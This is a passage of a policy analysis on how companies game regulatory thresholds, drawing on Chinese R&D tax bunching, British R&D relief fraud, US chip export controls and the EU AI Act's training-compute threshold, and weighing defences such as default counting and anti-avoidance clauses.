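These are good arguments for letting companies decide first, but they don't justify leaving the decision unchecked. Suppose compliance costs a provider €100,000 and the fine for wrongly avoiding it is €1 million. A provider that cares only about money will comply if its chance of being caught is above 10%. At 2%, its expected fine is only €20,000, which puts companies that classify themselves honestly at a disadvantage.

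### Proposed remedies

*Null Compliance* recommends a common public repository for audit reports, so that applicants don't have to search each employer's website. A register of claimed exceptions, like the EU's, goes further by including companies that say they don't have to comply. It would be more useful if companies had to give a short reason, a requirement the EU has just deleted. Even a provider that must keep technical details secret could explain in two sentences why its tool is only preparatory.

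Registers still miss companies that never register. To find them, officials can audit a random sample of those that say the law doesn't cover them. If 1,000 employers say so and 100 of them are wrong, checking 50 at random will find about five. If each check takes three days, all 50 will take 150 working days, less than one official works in a year. From five errors in 50, the regulator could estimate that between about 3% and 22% of the 1,000 employers are wrong. That range is wide, but New York City and California know far less now. The auditors would need the power to demand internal records, which the researchers say Local Law 144 doesn't give the city.

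Another remedy, which the researchers propose, is to presume that the law covers any tool that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer claims to use it and however the developer built it. Both employers in the earlier example would then need an audit. So would an employer whose spreadsheet awards a point for each year of experience, which may be broader coverage than legislators want.

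A presumption that employers can rebut would reduce this over-inclusion. The employer with the spreadsheet could show that its formula is simple and public, much as a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. An employer that claims to give a score little weight would have to produce records of how it made its decisions, and employers have little reason to keep such records under present law.

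## Gaming at the boundary of a definition

Companies that classify their own systems usually take the system as it is and ask whether the law covers it. If being covered would be expensive, they can change the system, or how they describe it, before they answer. Suppose a fire-safety law requires inspections of every business that stores more than 1,000 litres of solvent, and a furniture workshop stores 1,200. Its owner could avoid the inspections in four ways.

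| Response | What the owner does | Effect on the fire risk |
|---|---|---|
| Real change in the intended direction | Switches to water-based varnish and keeps 200 litres of solvent | Falls a lot |
| Relabelling | Records 300 litres as "cleaning fluid" | None |
| Designing to the limit | Installs a 990-litre tank | Falls slightly |
| Splitting | Forms two companies in the same building with 600 litres each | None |

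Legislators hope for the first response, and people usually call the other three gaming. A false record is illegal, but an owner with a 990-litre tank has broken no rule. There is also no sharp line between a real change and designing to the limit, since an owner who cut back to 700 litres would have done some of each.

### Bunching at a Chinese tax threshold

If inspectors found 40 workshops with just under 1,000 litres and two with just over, they would suspect that the threshold explained the difference. Economists call an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold "bunching". *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses bunching to study InnoCom, a programme that cuts the profit tax of high-tech companies if they spend a large enough share of their sales revenue on R&D.

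Until 2008 the threshold was 5% for every company, and those that qualified paid 15% tax instead of 33%. The government then lowered the standard rate to 25% and set separate thresholds of 6%, 4% and 3% for small, medium and large companies. Applicants also had to pass an audit and meet conditions on their products and their staff's qualifications.

The lower rate applied to a company's whole profit, so a small difference in R&D could save it a lot of tax. Suppose a large company has sales of 300 million yuan, a profit of 30 million and R&D of 7.5 million, or 2.5% of sales. It needs another 1.5 million of R&D to reach 3%. If it spends that money on new R&D, its profit falls to 28.5 million, but its profit after tax rises from 22.5 million to 24.2 million. If it instead reclassifies 1.5 million of existing office costs as R&D, its profit after tax rises to 25.5 million.

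Chen and colleagues examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Many companies reported R&D just above 3%, 4% or 6% of sales, the thresholds for a tax cut, and each size group bunched only at its own threshold. In 2006 and 2007, when the threshold was 5% for everyone, companies bunched only there. Large foreign-owned companies, which had their own low tax rates until 2008, didn't bunch before that year's reform but bunched at 3% afterwards. The tax cut is the only plausible explanation for all these patterns.

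To measure the response, economists estimate how many companies would have been near the threshold without it. They group companies into narrow bands by R&D intensity, meaning R&D as a share of sales, and fit a smooth curve to the bands far from the threshold:

expected number of companies = β₀ + β₁*d* + β₂*d*² + …

Here *d* is the R&D intensity of a band, and a computer finds the β's that fit best. Extending the curve across the bands near the threshold gives the expected numbers there. The figures below are an invented example with a threshold of 3%.

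| R&D intensity | Expected companies | Actual companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0–2.5% | 100 | 75 |
| 2.5–3.0% | 90 | 45 |
| 3.0–3.5% | 80 | 150 |

There are 70 fewer companies than expected below the threshold and 70 more above it. Calculated from the midpoint of each band, average R&D intensity has risen from 2.71% to 2.89%, an increase of 6.5%. Of the 190 companies expected below the threshold, 120 (63%) stayed there. The method assumes that companies outside these bands didn't respond to the tax cut.

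The next table gives the real estimates. The last column comes from a separate test for relabelling.

| Annual sales (yuan) | Threshold | Rise in reported R&D near the threshold, 2011 | Companies that could have responded but didn't, 2011 | Drop in other administrative expenses at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million (about $7.75 million) | 6% | 10% | 80% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50–200 million | 4% | 17% | 57% | 1.3% of sales |
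| Over 200 million (about $30 million) | 3% | 25% | 50% | 0.8% of sales |

Bunching shows that companies responded, but not whether they did more research or only reported more. Chen and colleagues could investigate this because Chinese companies record R&D under administrative expenses, alongside business travel and office equipment. A company that hires more researchers has no particular reason to spend less on travel, but one that relabels travel as research will report less travel spending. Other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at each threshold. For large companies, the drop equaled about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify.

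Chen and colleagues used these patterns and a model of how companies choose between research and relabelling to estimate that 24.2% of reported R&D was relabelled. They acknowledge that other expenses may also have dropped because some companies moved money from administration to research, or started to record research that they had previously overlooked. The estimate could therefore be too high.

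Understating sales would also have raised the companies' R&D intensity, but they apparently didn't do this. Chen and colleagues point out that the tax authorities hold invoices from each company's business partners, and that managers want to report high sales because their superiors judge them by sales. No outsider has a comparable record of whether an engineer's trip was for research.

### Goodhart's law and its limits

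In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply "Goodhart's law" to school tests, hospital waiting times and much else. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

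Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is too strong for the Chinese case. If 24% of reported R&D was relabelled, 76% was real, and Chen and colleagues found that doubling a company's real R&D raised its productivity by 9%. Reported R&D became a worse measure, but not a useless one. Goodhart's law doesn't predict how far a measure will deteriorate. That depends on how much people gain by changing the measure and how hard it is to change it without changing what it stands for. Kaplan's objection that perplexity is easy to game amounts to saying that people could easily change it without changing what it stands for.

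### Error and abuse in British R&D relief

British companies can also reduce their tax by doing R&D, under a definition that the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), says is based on an international standard. Until 2023, HMRC thought that only 3.6% of the relief for 2020–21 had gone to invalid claims. After auditing a random sample of 500 claims from small and medium-sized companies, it raised the estimate to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion (HMRC, 2023). Officials who check only suspicious claims can evidently miss most of the invalid ones.

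| Year of claims | Relief lost to error and fraud | Share of all R&D relief | Share in the scheme for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | £1.13 billion | 16.7% | 24.4% |
| 2021–22 | £1.34 billion | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| 2023–24 | £493 million | 6.4% | 11.1% |

The 2023–24 figures are the latest full estimates and come from HMRC's annual report, published in July 2026. The overall rate could be between 3.8% and 11.1%. For the two following years HMRC gives only an illustrative rate of 5.3%. It credits much of the improvement to a 2023 requirement to claim online and describe the research. But the rate for smaller companies in 2023–24 was not statistically different from the year before, so the size of that effect is uncertain. The head of the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government accounts, still qualified his opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts because of the level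 of error and fraud.

These totals combine honest mistakes, carelessness and deliberate abuse. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) partly separates them for smaller companies' claims in 2021–22. In 30% of the audited claims, the company had done no qualifying research, and in another 21% it had done some but claimed too much. Auditors found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of cases, which made up about 5% of the money claimed. Since 26% of the money claimed was invalid, the suspicious claims can account for at most about a fifth of the invalid amount.

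The true share of abuse may be larger, because HMRC classifies a claim as fraud only if a caseworker has evidence of deliberate misrepresentation. A caseworker who finds a routine software upgrade listed as research often can't tell whether the company misunderstood the definition or knew the work didn't qualify.

Error and abuse can also occur in the same claim. HMRC describes an imaginary restaurant whose owner is persuaded by an adviser that developing recipes is R&D. The restaurant receives £4,000 and pays the adviser £1,600, then has to return the full £4,000 plus interest a year later. The owner makes an honest mistake, but the adviser has a financial reason to encourage it. In the real audits, 91% of the money that hotels, restaurants and caterers claimed was invalid.

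Britain's R&D tax relief doesn't have a single threshold like China's, so there is no obvious place for companies to bunch. Any company that claims can gain from each extra pound of spending that looks like research. Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of relief makes relabelling easier, because officials have to spread their checks over many more claimants. HMRC had about 100 people checking R&D claims in 2020–21 and more than 500 by 2024, when it was examining 17% of claims.

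### Chips designed for an export limit

US export controls have led to a clear case of designing to the limit. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

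The limit on interconnect speed was 600 gigabytes a second, which Nvidia's A100 chip reached. For Chinese customers, Nvidia made the A800, which ran at 400 gigabytes a second but could do just as much arithmetic. It later made the H800, a similarly modified version of its more powerful H100. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* notes that Intel adapted a chip for China in a similar way. Georgetown University's CSET stresses that Nvidia's designs were legal, but American officials believed the chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek later trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, which gives the officials' view some support.

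The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the rule in October 2023.

| | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnect speed | A chip below the limit was exempt | No longer matters |
| Processing performance | Mattered only together with interconnect speed | Enough on its own to restrict a chip |
| Performance density | No limit | A new limit |
| Certain chips just below the limits | No special treatment | The exporter must notify the government first |

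Performance density is a chip's performance divided by its area. The law firm Hughes Hubbard writes in *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* that officials added it so that buyers couldn't get around the rule by using a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose a chip has a performance score of 6,000, above the limit of 4,800, and an area of 800 square millimetres. Two chips half that size would score only 3,000 each, but their density would still be 7.5, above the density limit of 5.92, so the rule would restrict them too.

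Nvidia responded with the H20, which had far less processing performance than the H100 but slightly faster memory. That made it much weaker for training models but good at running them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even this chip to China, but that summer it said it would grant licences.

The government later allowed sales of the H200, which is much more powerful. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that Nvidia sent these chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced an end to those sales. The government still permitted them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

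The Commerce Department had issued another rule the day before. It addresses a gap, described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, that let Chinese companies rent time abroad on chips they weren't allowed to buy. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Renting isn't one of the four responses in the solvent example, because neither the chips nor their description changed. The earlier rules covered exporting chips, and customers could use a chip without anyone exporting it to China.

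Nvidia could stay within the 2022 limit without making its chips much worse for training, because interconnect speed was only loosely related to what worried the government. Staying within the 2023 limit meant a much larger loss, since a chip with lower processing performance is worse for training. Even so, Chinese companies had about a year to buy A800s and H800s before the government changed the rule.

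### What is known about AI model thresholds

Erben and colleagues expect something similar with training compute. They warn that every definition of what counts gives developers a reason to choose designs that technically comply but defeat the purpose of counting. Heim and Koessler consider compute fairly hard to game because a developer that uses less of it generally gets a weaker model. They see gradual improvements in algorithms as ordinary progress, not circumvention.

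These positions are compatible. Heim and Koessler discuss the compute a developer uses, whereas the warning concerns the compute a rule counts. If a developer finds a design whose compute the rule only partly counts, it can report a lower total without weakening the model.

The reply is also less reassuring near the threshold. In Kaplan's 2020 scaling study, a language model's prediction error was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. The table applies this to two developers considering staying just below 10^25 FLOP.

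| Planned compute (FLOP) | Compute just below the threshold (FLOP) | Reduction in compute | Increase in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 9.9 × 10^24 | 18% | About 1% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 9.9 × 10^24 | 98% | About 22% |

To get under the threshold, the second developer would have to give up its place among the leading companies, so it has little reason to try. The first would lose very little and would avoid the duties for systemic risk, unless the European Commission designated its model anyway. Compute thresholds are therefore most vulnerable to gaming by developers slightly above the line, whose models are usually not the most advanced. The worrying exception is a developer with an unusually efficient method, whose model could be among the most advanced even with compute close to the threshold.

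The warning is a prediction based on incentives. By 2025, Erben and colleagues had seen no evidence of developers hiding compute by combining several models.

A case of gaming would be difficult to document. Economists used hundreds of thousands of tax returns to detect bunching in China, while Kumar and Manning expect only about 100 to 300 AI models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and most developers don't publish their compute. A model may also be just below the threshold for ordinary reasons. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the threshold compute, but a Chinese company with limited access to chips had good reason to use less compute whatever European law required. To show gaming, an investigator would probably need internal documents or an employee willing to explain why the company chose its design.

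Outsiders can observe responses to some other AI laws more easily. The employer that stopped using covered tools for jobs in New York City made a real change. Employers that denied relying solely on automated tools may have been relabelling their hiring practices or describing them accurately.

### Defences against gaming

Each of the main defences works better against some responses than others.

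| Defence | Relabelling | Designing to the limit | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting by default | Strong | Weak | Strong if the parts count together |
| Two independent measures | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Anti-avoidance clause | Strong | Depends on proof of purpose | Strong |
| Discretionary designation | Moderate | Strong if officials know about the model | Moderate |

Erben and colleagues recommend counting computation by default and excluding only what meets clear criteria. If a developer invented a new training technique, its compute would count from the first day, and the developer would have to argue for leaving it out. This approach would count some compute that should be left out, and every exclusion creates another boundary that somebody can exploit.

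The right default depends on what companies want. Companies that seek R&D relief want their work to meet the definition, so it makes sense to exclude an activity until they show that it qualifies, as the Frascati Manual's criteria do. Developers usually want their compute left out of the count, so a safer rule includes it until they show that it doesn't belong.

The second defence is to compare the two estimates of compute that Erben and colleagues want developers to report, one based on the model's design and the other on its hardware. A large difference would prompt questions, as would a model that performed unusually well for its reported compute. But honest estimates often differ too. A developer could get 8 × 10^24 FLOP from one method and 1.1 × 10^25 from the other, so the comparison can't settle cases near the threshold. Unusually good performance may also mean only that the developer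 is efficient.

A second measure is also more useful if it comes from someone other than the developer. Chinese companies relabelled expenses that only they recorded, but apparently didn't falsify sales for which their customers held invoices. A cloud company's rental records could serve the same purpose as those invoices. If the developer supplies both measures, a regulator can catch careless mistakes more easily than a consistent false account.

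Existing laws offer models for the third defence. Under a 2016 EU directive, tax authorities must ignore an arrangement if it has no valid commercial reason and one of its main purposes is to gain a tax advantage that defeats the aim of the law. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay below its thresholds. The AI Act lets authorities fine a provider that misclassifies a high-risk system to avoid the rules, but that provision doesn't concern training compute.

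In Kaplow's terms, an anti-avoidance clause is a standard that protects a rule, so it gives up some of the certainty that made the rule attractive. It works best when an arrangement has no sensible explanation other than avoidance, as with two companies that share one building and one stock of solvent. Developers can nearly always give a good engineering reason for using less compute, starting with its cost. A clause that required proof of purpose would do little to stop them from designing a model to stay just within the limit, though it could still deter them from splitting one project into several on paper.

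Designation depends on a model's capabilities and impact, so officials don't have to establish what the developer intended. This is the best of the four defences against designing to the limit, but officials can use it only if they know that a model exists and is capable enough. The American chip rule addresses this problem by requiring exporters to give notice of certain chips just below the limits. Mondaq, a legal news site, describes these chips as a "grey zone" that the government may later restrict. The AI Act has no comparable band below its compute threshold. A duty to send the Commission a short notice of any model above, say, 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be a small burden on developers and would help officials find models to examine.

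Such discretion let the government act against the H20, a chip that met every published limit, but the government reversed its decision within months. A company that expects officials to change their minds may prefer to lobby them instead of changing its product.

Legislators can also reduce the reward for gaming. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a larger tax cut attracted more companies with a strong motive to relabel. The AI Act also has a large step at 10^25 FLOP, where a provider's duties go from fairly light to the full set for systemic risk. If some of those duties started at a lower threshold and the most expensive ones at a higher one, developers would gain less by staying just below either. This would complicate the law and give officials two boundaries to watch instead of one.
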